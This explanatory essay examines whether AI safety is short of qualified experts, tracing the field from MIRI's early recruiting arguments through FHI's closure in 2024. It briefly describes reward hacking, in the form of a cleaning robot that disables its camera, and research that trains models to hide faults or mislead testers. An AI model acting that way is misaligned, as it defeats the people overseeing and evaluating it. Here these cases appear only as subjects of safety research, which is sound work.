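# Whether AI safety is short of qualified experts, and how the field has grown since 2003

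## What a shortage of experts would mean

AI safety is work meant to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence systems, especially advanced ones. Since the early 2000s, people worried about such systems have said that too few people can do this work well.

Technical AI safety is research and engineering on AI systems themselves, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities or studying its internal computations. It includes most research on alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. AI governance is work on the laws, policies, standards and institutions that steer AI, including legal research, lobbying and writing AI companies' internal rules. The field also employs generalists, who run operations, manage programmes and recruit.

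People disagree about who counts as an AI safety worker. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that there are about 1,100 full-time workers, based on a list of safety organisations and a guess at the staff of each. In the comments, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, an academic group, objected that this counts people at safety organisations rather than people doing safety work, and misses many Chinese groups and academics who never use the "AI safety" label. The paper also counted 10 technical workers at the researcher's own centre, where the researcher would have counted 18. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence said the paper overcounted there, listing 25 people when perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work.

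"Qualified" is also hard to define. No licence or degree certifies safety researchers, so employers decide who is qualified, and they want different people. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, a 2024 report by MATS, which runs a large research fellowship, reported that safety teams at the big AI companies preferred "iterators", who run experiments quickly on an established line of research, to "amplifiers", who manage and coordinate. Organisations of 10 to 30 people preferred amplifiers. Governance jobs may require a particular citizenship, a security clearance or residence in Brussels.

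MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that employers gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate, or to the opinion of a trusted colleague who had, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. Employers may therefore overlook qualified candidates from outside their network. A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety* similarly complained that many employers ask for start-up experience even though people can learn the same skills elsewhere.

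Estimates of how many applicants are qualified depend heavily on where the bar is set. A founder of Apollo Research, then a new organisation for testing AI models, guessed in *There should be more AI safety orgs* that there were between 2 and 20 suitable people for every available place. The low figure counts those who could contribute within a month of starting, and the high figure adds those who would need up to six months and decent mentoring. The founder acknowledged having no solid method, but a tenfold difference from moving the bar a few months is a reason to be cautious about any single figure for "qualified" applicants.

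### Four claims in one word

When Americans worried about a shortage of engineers in the 1950s, the economists Blank and Stigler (1957) complained in *The Demand and Supply of Scientific Personnel* that people seldom defined "shortage" and used it in several senses. The word is also ambiguous in AI safety, where it covers at least four claims, any of which can be true when another is false.

Some people use "shortage" to mean that the field is too small for its problem. The Apollo founder compared the 100 to 500 people then working on alignment with the 130,000 who worked on the Manhattan Project and the 400,000 on the Apollo space programme, and concluded that the field should grow about a thousandfold. Yet the same founder was turning away applicants who met a reasonable bar, and saw other organisations doing so too, so there were more qualified applicants than posts even though the field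 was too small by this measure. The comparison assumes that alignment work can be divided among many people, as in a big engineering project. Someone who thinks progress depends on a few good ideas would set the target far lower. Blank and Stigler declined to discuss shortages of this type because nobody agreed on the goal.

Employers who report a shortage usually mean only that they cannot fill posts at the pay they offer. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, has struggled to find good candidates to run its grant programmes, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026), a survey of about three years of writing on hiring in the field. Someone could accept this and still think that the dangers of AI are exaggerated and that the field is large enough. Places can also go unfilled when there are plenty of applicants. Many fellowships (fixed-term programmes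 in which newcomers do supervised work) admit fewer people than they have room for, even though acceptance rates below 3 per cent are common.

A field can also have plenty of one kind of person and too few of another. Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026, while organisations are looking for research managers and senior people who can work independently. The field's total size is a poor measure of this kind of shortage. Another thousand juniors would enlarge the field but leave it just as short of managers, or shorter, since juniors need managing.

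A shortage can also mean too little capacity to train and supervise newcomers. MATS Research found that even where money is available, a senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of supervision drops. A field may therefore have enough senior researchers but too little of their time. The Apollo founder observed that many capable mentors work full-time at large AI companies, where taking on many newcomers is unappealing. The founder also doubted that the limit is as strict as people say, because some fairly junior researchers have managed people in other industries and would make decent mentors if an organisation gave them the chance. Some of the larger organisations that MATS Research spoke to clearly had capacity to grow, but internal rules on headcount stopped them.

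### Binding constraints

A binding constraint, also called a bottleneck, is the input that would raise output most if there were a little more of it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each safety project needs one research lead (someone who can choose problems, run a project alone and supervise others), three juniors and $600,000 a year.

| Input | Available | Needed per project | Projects it allows |
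| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research leads | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Juniors | 60 | 3 | 20 |
| Money per year | $12 million | $600,000 | 20 |

The number of projects is the smallest figure in the last column:

projects = min(leads, juniors ÷ 3, money ÷ $600,000) = min(10, 20, 20) = 10

Suppose a field has 10 project leads, 60 juniors and $12 million, and each project needs one lead, three juniors and $600,000. The field can run only 10 projects, which leaves 30 juniors without a place and $6 million unspent. An eleventh lead would add a project, but another 60 juniors or $12 million would not. This holds only until the field has 20 leads. At that point all the juniors and money are in use, so a twenty-first project would need another lead, three more juniors and another $600,000.

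People in AI safety would call this imaginary field talent-constrained, meaning that a lack of suitable people holds it back more than a lack of money does. (A funding-constrained field has the opposite problem.) The careers charity 80,000 Hours did much to popularise this language with *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), but soon regretted it. The field in the table is short of "talent", yet sixty talented juniors cannot help. In *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* (2018), the charity conceded that fields lack specific skills and seldom talent in general. It added that a gap often exists because the skill is rare, so the gap may be evidence that most people *cannot* easily contribute. It also pointed out that an organisation can lack both people and money, or neither. Several organisations in its 2018 survey reported neither shortage; they may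 be held back by limited management capacity, or by not knowing what to do next.

The arithmetic so far treats the three inputs as fixed, but they can change. Higher pay, for example, may attract more leads. They would have to come from outside the field, since a lead who moves from one safety organisation to another adds nothing to the total. If an extra $100,000 a year for every lead brought in two more, twelve projects at $700,000 each would cost $8.4 million, which the field can afford. The two extra projects would add $2.4 million to the bill, double the old price for each, but they would be funded with money that had seemed useless.

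The idle $6 million could also pay for training. Suppose two of the ten leads stop running projects for a year to bring two juniors up to their own level. The field then runs 8 projects in the first year and 12 in each year after. By the end of the second year it has run as many projects as it would have without the training, and from the third year it is ahead. If the training takes three years instead of one, the field catches up only at the end of the sixth year. For anyone who expects dangerous AI systems within a few years, the length of the training may determine whether it is worth doing at all.

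Funding and the supply of experts are constraints that depend on each other. It is therefore more useful to ask how quickly, and at what cost, funding can add the kind of experts who are scarce than to ask whether the field is short of money or people.

### Whether a shortage is only low pay

The economists Blank and Stigler argued that salaries rise when employers seek more engineers than there are. Some employers then make do with fewer, more people eventually train as engineers, and the gap closes. An employer who reports a shortage but never raises pay may only be offering too low a wage. Blank and Stigler allowed that a real shortage could exist in a free market, and defined it as supply growing more slowly than demand at the salaries of the recent past. Such a shortage should push salaries up, and so should be visible in pay records.

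They found that in the early 1950s, amid talk of a shortage, engineers' salaries relative to the average earnings of all employees were about a third lower than in 1929. Engineers' starting salaries jumped after the Korean War broke out, but those of new graduates in accounting and general business rose at the same rate, so the jump is poor evidence of a shortage specific to engineers. The working paper *How and Why Government, Universities, and Industry Create Domestic Labor Shortages* takes the objection much further, arguing that in a market economy long-term shortages arise only where employers or governments tamper with wages.

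The usual reply is that training takes time. *Workforce Trends in Computer Science* (Bound and Morales, 2018) describes a line of economic research which holds that the supply of scientists and engineers barely responds to pay in the short run, because more people must first finish degrees. If demand keeps rising in the meantime, the gap may not close. *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (Arrow and Capron, 1959) models this for the engineers of the 1950s, and Köllő, Nagy and Tóth summarise the mechanism as continuously rising demand that generates a shortage. In an invented example, employers want 100 research leads today and 20 per cent more each year, and a lead takes three years to train. People who start training now to fill today's gap will finish when employers want 173.

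Employers might also hesitate to raise pay for more ordinary reasons. 80,000 Hours noted that many candidates for this work do not care very much about money, and that fairness may oblige an employer to give existing staff the same rise. If an employer with ten staff on $100,000 each raises everyone's pay by 10 per cent to attract an eleventh, its pay bill goes from $1 million to $1.21 million, so the extra hire costs $210,000.

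The reply is persuasive for research leads, whose judgement comes from years of doing research. It is much less persuasive for finance or legal staff, whom safety organisations can typically hire from outside the field, as Zurek reports. Pay is still relevant evidence even when training is slow. If leads are scarce and nobody can train more of them quickly, employers should be bidding up their pay in the meantime, so records of leads' pay alongside that of comparable engineers would do much to test the claim.

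The objection is also irrelevant to whether the field is large enough for its problem. Most of the people whom safety work would protect are not hiring experts, so the field could be far too small even if every post were filled at a wage that satisfied everybody.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (1999) warned that there is no single measure of an occupational shortage, and that vacancies alone do not prove one. A headcount of the AI safety field measures its size and growth, but not how many people the problem requires.

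Interviews record employers' views, including which skills they think they lack, but employers have little reason to mention poor pay. MATS Research calls its study a synthesis of impressions. It chose the organisations itself and spoke to fewer people in governance, and its main work is training researchers. Zurek cautions that her survey relies heavily on publications from MATS and a few others.

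Application figures show how many people want to enter the field, but they give almost no information about how good those people are. Someone who applies to five programmes also appears five times in the totals.

Follow-up studies of trainees come closest to measuring what training adds, provided they have a comparison group. MATS reports that 80 per cent of its pre-2025 participants went on to work in AI safety. The programme would have added 20 percentage points if 60 per cent of equally strong applicants who just missed a place had also done so, but 70 points if only 10 per cent had.

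## The early argument that expertise was scarce, 2003 to 2012

In the early 2000s the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, was trying to work out how to make advanced AI safe. Its research fellow Eliezer Yudkowsky hoped to build "Friendly AI", an AI that would have good aims and keep them as it became more intelligent than people. In May 2003 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, posted a criticism of the institute's guidelines to two mailing lists. Yudkowsky's reply is an early and clear statement of the view that AI safety depends on experts and that very few of them exist.

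Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, argued that whoever paid for the most powerful AI systems would decide their aims. Corporations would choose profit and governments would choose political and military power, whatever their researchers preferred. The most powerful systems would run on $5 billion computers owned by rich organisations rather than the $5,000 machines on researchers' desks. He thought only a strong public movement could make those organisations protect everybody's interests, through regulation and an agency to monitor AI projects. He compared such regulation with the rules on cars, household chemicals and pollution. He also complained that the guidelines left words such as "good" and "mistaken" undefined, so a company could interpret them as it pleased.

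In *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, Yudkowsky (2003) granted that his theory was incomplete but rejected regulation. He said he could not write guidelines that would make a project safe unless the researcher understood the subject deeply enough to have written them from scratch. He allowed that rules simple enough for anyone to follow might exist in theory, but said he could not write them.

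Rules normally reduce the need for experts. A builder who could never have worked out a fire code can still follow one, so a few people who understand fire can make thousands of buildings safer. If nobody can write such a code for AI, every project needs its own experts, and the number of teams with the necessary understanding limits the number of safe projects. Extra money and computers would not help. A regulator would not help either, because its inspectors would have to judge whether a design's aims were safe, which Yudkowsky did not believe government staff could do.

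The argument also depends on the claim that making AI safe takes more understanding than building it. If both took the same understanding, anyone able to build a dangerous system could make it safe, and there would be no separate shortage of safety experts. The institute had once come close to assuming that they did. Hibbard quoted an earlier document in which it predicted that the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who were the most likely to handle the problem. By May 2003, Yudkowsky was warning that people with enough computing power might "brute-force" AI without understanding it, but that nobody could brute-force friendliness. If so, cheaper computers increase the number of dangerous projects but not the number of people who can make them safe.

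Hibbard's main objection holds even if Yudkowsky was right about guidelines. An expert who knows how to make an AI safe may have an employer who wants something else. Yudkowsky answered that anyone capable of mastering so difficult an art would hardly use it for something "so small and mean". This was a guess about the character of people who did not yet exist. Plenty of history supported Hibbard's warning against trusting the good intentions of individuals. He was also right that rich organisations would own the largest computers.

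Much of their disagreement was about how fast AI would develop. Yudkowsky expected an AI that could rapidly improve itself, which would leave officials no time to watch and adjust. He thought Hibbard was assuming that AI would arrive gradually and that everyone would have much the same technology. He allowed that AI systems unable to improve themselves in this way might be a matter for ordinary politics. The exchange then became heated. On 29 May Yudkowsky wrote that Congress was incapable of understanding how little it knew, and Hibbard accused the institute of contempt for the general public, though he did draft an enforceable regulation when the institute asked for one. The speed of development matters a great deal to the claim that expertise is scarce, because many people are useful if AI develops gradually and inspectors and ordinary engineers can learn from early mistakes, but only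 those who already understand it are useful if it develops suddenly.

### A recruiting text meant to scare people away

The institute described the people it wanted in "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer". (A seed AI is designed to improve itself.) The blog post *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017) dates the text to 2003, when Yudkowsky was 24. One reader dates it to about 2002, and it had appeared by May 2004, when the institute's bulletin linked to it as the requirements for joining the team.

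Yudkowsky's standard was so high that, by one reader's summary, the best programmers on the planet might not meet it. He would accept "nongeniuses" for tasks that did not involve the deep problems, but there might be few such places and competition for them would be very tight. For these places he wanted programming ability, experience and steady output, and he thought some cognitive science would help. He gave little weight to academic training and was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful", though he would not permanently disqualify people who had one. People who met neither standard could give money.

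He added that he had written much of the text to scare people away, and that the people he would eventually hire did not need to read it all. But this filter depends on how applicants rate themselves, so it deters a brilliant but modest person and not a mediocre, confident one. In its *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (2009), for a programme that brought newcomers to work with its staff, the institute admitted that more than one brilliant, capable person had not made contact for fear of not being "good enough". Several readers of the call blamed the seed AI text, including one who had thought they could not help the institute and was now applying. Yudkowsky replied that the bar applied to the people who would build the AI, not to everyone who might work for the institute, and that the text needed updating.

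"More than one" might mean two, so nobody can say how much of the shortage the institute caused. The text also did harm outside the pool of possible recruits. A machine-learning researcher told the blogger behind *Yudkowsky and MIRI* that a crank had clearly written it, and the researcher had a low opinion of everything connected with its author. When the blogger asked Yudkowsky about the text in 2017, he compared it to an old scientific paper that he would no longer write the same way but would not retract.

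### The case for training people years ahead

Yudkowsky (2006) made the argument most fully in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". He drafted the chapter in August 2006 for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Oxford University Press published in 2008. He was answering people who agreed that Friendly AI was important but thought it was too early to work on it, and who feared that anyone who tried would fail or produce bad science.

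Yudkowsky replied that the necessary knowledge already existed but was scattered across several fields. A researcher would have to combine decision theory, probability theory, information theory, evolutionary biology, two branches of psychology and AI itself. The premise that this knowledge already existed is very hard to test. Building a safe AI from it would confirm the premise, but a failure might only mean that nobody had yet combined the fields properly.

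He then pointed out that no curriculum had prepared a large pool of researchers to do this. Anyone can check this by looking for such courses and the people who have taken them, and it could stop being true if people created a curriculum.

For the next premise, about time, Yudkowsky cited a "ten-year rule" from work by Hayes in 1981, which holds that nobody achieves outstanding performance in any field without at least ten years of effort. Mozart began composing at four but took another 13 years to compose outstanding symphonies. Yudkowsky said his own experience of learning the subject made him more worried about this.

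The rule can be tested in principle, since it implies that nobody with less than ten years' work behind them will produce an outstanding result in AI safety. But the test depends heavily on what counts towards the ten years. If a mathematician's earlier training counts, a newcomer aged 30 may already have done most of them, and the field could quickly recruit experts from neighbouring subjects. If only work on Friendly AI counts, hardly anyone in 2006 could have completed them, since the institute was only six years old. The evidence for the rule also comes from pursuits such as music and tennis, where a beginner has to catch up with established masters. In a field without masters, a beginner may be able to do something new much sooner. Many useful jobs also don't require outstanding performance.

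Yudkowsky did not think that money could shorten the wait. He predicted that if the Gates Foundation offered $100 million in grants for Friendly AI, a thousand scientists would at once rewrite their proposals to look relevant. He argued that they would not be interested in the problem itself, since they had shown no curiosity before someone offered to pay them. He thought too much money in an unprepared field would produce "anti-science", a mess of false solutions.

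Large grants for AI safety did arrive later, which makes it possible to check whether scientists relabelled their existing work. Sincerity is harder to observe, though a researcher who keeps working on a problem after the grant runs out is probably interested in it. Judging whether the solutions are false is harder still, because it requires the expertise that is supposed to be scarce.

The inference about motives is weak in any case. Scientists who showed no curiosity about Friendly AI may never have heard of it. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who donated to the institute, said in an edited conversation (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) that the AI developers he had spoken to were not necessarily aware of the problem. A scientist with a laboratory to pay for may also be curious about many things that nobody funds. In that case, a grant makes the work possible without changing the scientist's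 interests.

Yudkowsky concluded that people who could make progress on Friendly AI had to start training full-time years before anyone urgently needed them. By the ten-year rule, someone who began in 2006 would be ready in 2016. He wanted multi-year grants for brilliant, unproven young scientists who had chosen the subject themselves, and said this would take considerably more funding than existed. He objected only to a large, sudden increase in funding, and accepted that a lack of long-term funding was already a problem.

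Training people ten years ahead also requires knowing what to teach them. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, took part in the 2011 conversation and thought the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they might not apply to what happened. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, compared the institute's research to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use. If they were right, early training could produce experts in the wrong subject. Tallinn answered that he put the probability of dying in an AI disaster in double digits, and that someone with a terminal disease does not wait for a better time to look for a cure. That is a good reason to try something, but it does not guarantee that skills learned early will stay useful.

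### Whether money was just as scarce

The institute may also have lacked experts because it could not pay them. In May 2004 its executive director, Emerson (2004), used *The SIAI Voice* to ask major donors to match other people's gifts up to $10,000. The appeal could raise at most $20,000, all for a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky, and by then one donor had pledged $2,000. For March and April, the institute listed $8,600 in single gifts, plus $280 a month from five regular supporters.

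In the same bulletin, Emerson called the search for Friendly AI developers a top priority and said the institute needed the very best it could find. It had two confirmed team members, including Yudkowsky. Volunteers who qualified might be able to start immediately, but Emerson didn't mention paying them.

An employer in this position cannot learn much about how rare good candidates are. Perhaps hardly anyone in the world could do the work, or perhaps several hundred people could but needed to earn a living. Blank and Stigler would have told the institute to offer a proper wage before complaining of a shortage. But more money would not have let it start building at once. Its policy was not to begin a project this dangerous until it had proved that the result would be good for humanity, and it was relying on Yudkowsky's unfinished theory for the proof. A salary would have bought more of his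 time, but would not by itself have produced a second theorist.

By 2011 the institute was much better off. Karnofsky interviewed its staff for GiveWell that February and recorded expenses of about $500,000 a year. He put its income at $500,000 to $700,000, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky now earned about $80,000, four times the most that the 2004 appeal could have raised. When Karnofsky asked whether substantially more funding would let the institute expand, the staff said they had no immediate plans for more, although they were thinking about better premises and one colleague had an idea for a separate research group that needed funding. They liked to have a small surplus in case they met great people to hire. They said a project to build Friendly AI could cost several million dollars a year, but only once they had the right groundwork and team. Tallinn also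 had the impression in May that the institute had enough money for what it was doing.

This is fairly good evidence that money was not what limited the institute in 2011, because charities seldom tell a charity evaluator that they have no plans for more funding. It is weaker evidence that suitable people were rare. The staff were still laying the groundwork, and an organisation that does not yet know what its next researcher would do has little use for a new researcher or the money to hire one. Pay was also still low for some posts. One critic of an institute job advertisement pointed out that schoolteachers had some of the skills it listed and generally earned much more than the $36,000 on offer. The critic suspected that the institute wanted believers who would sacrifice income for the cause.

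### Muehlhauser's plan for a team of mathematicians

Luke Muehlhauser, who was running the institute by 2012, tried to plan how to recruit people despite the shortage. In *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, Muehlhauser (2012) called the people he wanted "superhero mathematicians". They would probably have to be good enough to win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, because Friendly AI would require a lot of new mathematics. They would also have to be trustworthy, altruistic, hard-working, unusually rational, and so committed to reducing AI risk that they would not leave for Google or a hedge fund and take dangerous knowledge with them. He thought the number of people on Earth who qualified might be very close to zero.

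Much of that follows from the length of the list. The United States sends only six contestants to the Olympiad each year, and a commenter estimated that there were fewer than 500 medallists a year worldwide. As an illustration, if one in three of 500 medallists met each of the other five requirements, and the requirements were independent, about two candidates a year would be left. If only one in ten met each requirement, there would be one candidate every 200 years. How strictly an employer interprets "altruistic" or "rational" can therefore matter more than the number of brilliant mathematicians.

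Muehlhauser proposed to develop the people he could not find. He thought mathematical ability was the hardest of these traits to change, so the institute would start with people who had it and teach them about AI risk and rationality. It would then focus on the few who became deeply committed, choose the most altruistic and determined of them, and give those people a three-month trial. He noted that every step would cost money. Sixteen months earlier, the institute had told GiveWell that it had no immediate plans for more funding. Now it had a plan to spend money on producing experts, much as in the earlier example of the invented field with an idle $6 million.

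In a companion post, *Reaching young math/compsci talent* (2012), Muehlhauser explained that he was looking for young people in particular because they were more open to radical ideas, had not yet settled into careers, and were better at inventing mathematics, an ability that declines with age. The institute was planning a summer programme for gifted school pupils, costing roughly $30,000. It also planned to send bright students copies of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which contains Yudkowsky's chapter.

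Readers disputed the claim about age. One cited a 1988 review by Simonton, which found that mathematicians' output peaked in their late twenties or early thirties and later fell to less than a quarter of the maximum, although the average quality of each contribution did not change. The same reader then remembered other studies that had found middle-aged scientists the most productive. Another asked whether the institute would turn away the physicist Edward Witten, who was 60, and Muehlhauser said that obviously it would not. The age at which output peaks affects whom a field should train. If mastery takes ten years and output peaks at about 30, people need to start at about 20, but a professor of 40 has time to retrain if output holds up into middle age.

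The requirement for Olympiad-level mathematics drew more criticism. A young mathematician objected that a new theory needs a few people with creative ideas and many more who can understand those ideas and work them out in detail, so the institute could accept more average mathematicians, who would be much cheaper. Another reader suggested paying outsiders to solve separate, well-defined problems, which would require no training in AI or rationality.

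These suggestions are sensible, but they work only if someone can divide the research into problems that an ordinary mathematician can work on. The institute had not yet done so in 2012. Muehlhauser listed "Write Open Problems in Friendly AI" among the things he could do with enough funding. Until somebody wrote that list, a good mathematician who wanted to help would first have had to work out what the problems were, which is a far rarer skill than solving them. The shortage of qualified people was thus partly due to a lack of well-defined problems, and the people already there might have eased it with a few months' work.

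An Olympiad medal is a poor guide to research ability. One medallist pointed out that most people at that level have no medal and that some medallists fall short of it. Other readers noted that contestants train on artificial problems and would need another five to ten years before they could do basic research. Nor had other employers recruited every medallist. A gold medallist wrote that in twenty years nobody had got in touch about a project that needed mathematicians, although a medallist from the equivalent contest in computing had heard from many finance firms and start-ups. The standard has since dated in a way that nobody on the thread predicted, because a Google AI system reached the gold-medal level in 2025, according to *what ai scores while we can still keep score* (2026).

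One reader doubted that mathematics was the scarce skill. The institute seemed to be planning a team of mathematicians around a single philosophical thinker, Yudkowsky, and the reader asked who would catch his mistakes. The reader thought the institute should not build the team if it did not expect to find a second thinker of his type.

### Karnofsky's critique

Karnofsky had a less flattering explanation for the institute's lack of experts. He agreed that AI could threaten human survival, but in his 2011 interview he said that the people who ought to know best mostly ignored the institute's arguments or disagreed with them for the same reasons he did. Open Philanthropy, the funder he went on to lead (now called Coefficient Giving), also began its inquiry by asking why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with the arguments. An organisation can fail to attract experts because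 none exist, or because those who know about it are not persuaded.

Karnofsky also doubted that the institute's staff were experts themselves. He saw few impressive achievements, and thought that people with rare insights into AI should be able to turn them into something harmless and useful, such as better speech recognition. The staff replied that they had often changed direction, and that releasing knowledge of general use in building AI could be dangerous. Tallinn vouched for their intelligence and, comparing their work to a search for a cure, saw no reason to expect commercial by-products. The worry about releasing dangerous knowledge may have been reasonable, but if the best work has to stay private, it is almost impossible for outsiders to check whether a team has rare expertise.

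In 2012 Karnofsky complained in a long critique, "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute", that the institute had published practically nothing on whether advanced AI might work as a "tool" rather than an "agent". He had explained the idea to Tallinn a year earlier with the example of Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but does not drive the car. A tool AI would report the likely results of different actions and leave the decision to people. Much of the research on giving AI good aims might then be unnecessary, and so might the experts in it. Tallinn thanked Karnofsky for a scenario he had not considered, but answered the next day that someone could easily connect the tool to a simple program that acted on its advice, which would make it as dangerous as an agent.

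In his reply to Karnofsky's 2012 critique, Yudkowsky wrote that tool AI had not been the obvious solution to John McCarthy, I. J. Good or Marvin Minsky, who were among the first people to think seriously about machine intelligence. This is a fair defence against the charge of negligence, but it fits less well with the idea that only people with many years of training can contribute. Karnofsky had said that he knew very little about AI research, yet he had raised an objection that the institute needed to answer. Still, it is easier to criticise a solution than to build one, and a field may need rare experts to solve its problems while still learning a good deal from clever outsiders.

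Muehlhauser published his own reply to Karnofsky on 10 July 2012. A month earlier, in *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, he had already conceded that the institute, like many nonprofits with less than $1 million a year, had struggled to attract the executives it needed to run well. In the previous nine months it had acquired a donor database, a strategic plan and an office where its staff worked together, and it was now hiring a professional bookkeeper. Yudkowsky's arguments of 2003 and 2006 concerned people who could solve the hardest problems in AI, but the institute also lacked people who could manage an office, whom it could have hired from almost anywhere.

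## Organisations founded, closed and left since 2003

While the Singularity Institute was looking for brilliant mathematicians, philosophers at Oxford University were working on some of the same dangers. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) there in 2005, initially for three years, to study large questions about humanity's future. It drew on philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics, but according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by one of its members (Sandberg, 2024), it had just three salaried researchers besides Bostrom early on.

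Much of what the institute's researchers studied depended on funding. The European Union paid for their first major project, on the ethics of enhancing human abilities, and they pursued their own questions alongside it. The panels that appointed new staff included outside academics, who had to be able to understand what a candidate would produce. Someone with good ideas about AI but no recognisable academic record would probably have struggled to be appointed.

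AI became a main subject at FHI because of a book Bostrom began in 2009 about threats to human survival. Its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. FHI also hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical AI safety researchers, and held conferences where philosophers met people who built AI. Demis Hassabis spoke at one in January 2011, soon after co-founding the AI company DeepMind, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave the main address at another in 2013.

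### Machine-learning researchers join

After *Superintelligence*, the field began to recruit from machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico with people who worried about advanced AI. Many AI researchers still doubted there was any real science in AI safety. FHI's staff responded by publishing regularly at AI conferences, where sceptics could judge the work by their own standards.

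The 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" made it much easier for such people to contribute. Its lead author was Dario Amodei, who five years earlier had complained that the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were too vague. He and his colleagues, most of them at Google and OpenAI, described five problems using the example of a cleaning robot. A robot that earns a reward whenever it sees no mess might disable its own camera, which researchers call reward hacking. A student can study this in a simulation by training a robot on the faulty reward, counting how often it hacks the reward, then changing the reward and counting again. The paper was much like the list of open problems that Muehlhauser had wanted to write in 2012, but machine-learning researchers could recognise its problems, which were rather different from the mathematics he had in mind.

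Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley the same year. A doctoral student could now work on safety under an established computer science professor and earn an ordinary doctorate. This helped fill the training gap that Yudkowsky had pointed out in 2006.

FHI brought in people with other training because its staff had concluded that technical solutions might not be enough, since somebody would still have to make companies and governments use them. Allan Dafoe joined in 2017 to set up a programme on AI governance, which grew into the institute's largest team. FHI never lacked applicants, but Sandberg and his colleagues often felt that the applicants were too absorbed in narrow topics and had little interest in connecting their research with anyone else's. In 2018 the institute began offering promising young researchers two years to learn to work more broadly. A mathematician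 who could have joined the Singularity Institute might therefore have been unqualified for FHI, and someone who could have joined FHI was even more likely to be unqualified for the Singularity Institute.

### From proofs to experiments

From 2013 MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, concentrated on "agent foundations", the mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner should think and act. One problem is how such a reasoner should think about a world that contains it. In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to research that needed more engineering. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, recalls in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that by December 2020 its leaders had concluded that this push had "largely failed".

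AI companies were developing a different kind of safety research. DeepMind and OpenAI both had safety teams, and in 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees, including Amodei, founded Anthropic. These companies trained large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text and can answer questions or write software. Safety researchers could now experiment on real systems as well as reason about hypothetical ones. For instance, they could train a model to hide a fault and then check whether a proposed test detected it.

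Work like this needs good programmers who know how models learn and can interpret noisy results. Thousands of people had already learned these skills in universities and technology companies for reasons unrelated to safety. Newcomers can also improve quickly, because a badly designed experiment often fails within days, while a mistake in a theory of ideal reasoners may go unnoticed for years. Employers can judge candidates by asking them to run an experiment. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument that a field must start training its experts ten years ahead, at least for people who carry out someone else's research plan. Choosing which experiments are worth running is a separate skill, and industry experience does not guarantee it.

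MIRI helped set up a shared office for Redwood Research, a nonprofit founded in 2021 to run experiments on AI models. Bourgon writes that MIRI often told researchers and engineers to apply to Redwood if they did not obviously fit MIRI's own "far more unusual and constrained research niches".

Two more nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, were operating independently by the end of 2023. Both test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, which requires people who can think of ways a model might mislead its testers. Governments began to want the same skills. Britain opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and the United States announced one at the same time. Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to create another, inspired by Britain's, according to LawAI's *Germany Establishes an AI Security Institute* (2026).

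In 2003 Yudkowsky did not believe that government staff could judge whether an AI design was safe. The new institutes addressed this objection by hiring specialists. In 2024, for example, the American institute chose Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety. He had worked on alignment at OpenAI and then founded the nonprofit from which METR emerged. Hiring people like him gives a government expertise, but it also makes governments, companies and nonprofits compete for the same few people.

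MIRI's leaders would say that the people in the wider pool are qualified for the wrong work. Bourgon says most of the field works on topics outside the core difficulties of alignment, or in ways that assume those difficulties away. The disagreement depends on whether experiments with today's models are a good guide to the behaviour of much more capable systems. If they are, the field found a large supply of useful workers after 2016, but if not, it may be as short of the people it needs as it was in 2012. MIRI's record doesn't settle this, because its carefully chosen researchers also failed, by their own account, which could mean that the problem is extremely hard or that MIRI chose the wrong approach.

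### Closures and changes of direction

Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff and was squeezing desks in wherever they would fit. In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring or raising money. One administrator worked out that a small grant had taken 308 emails to reach the institute's account after the funder and the university had approved it. The governance team left the university in 2021 to escape these restrictions and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

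The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had plenty of applicants and money, since a large part of a 2018 grant went unspent, but it lacked permission to hire. Sandberg admits some bias in his history. FHI's closing statement gives the same dates and mentions "administrative headwinds", but it also presents the institute's side of the dispute. The faculty's hiring freeze would have had the same effect on the number of researchers even if there were good reasons for it.

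Many FHI staff had left during the freeze, and some of them started nonprofits or went to other research groups, so the field did not lose 40 people when the institute closed. But it did lose an unusual employer. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough calls FHI one of the quirkiest and most ambitious academic institutes in the world. Someone who fits no university department may have trouble finding another employer like it.

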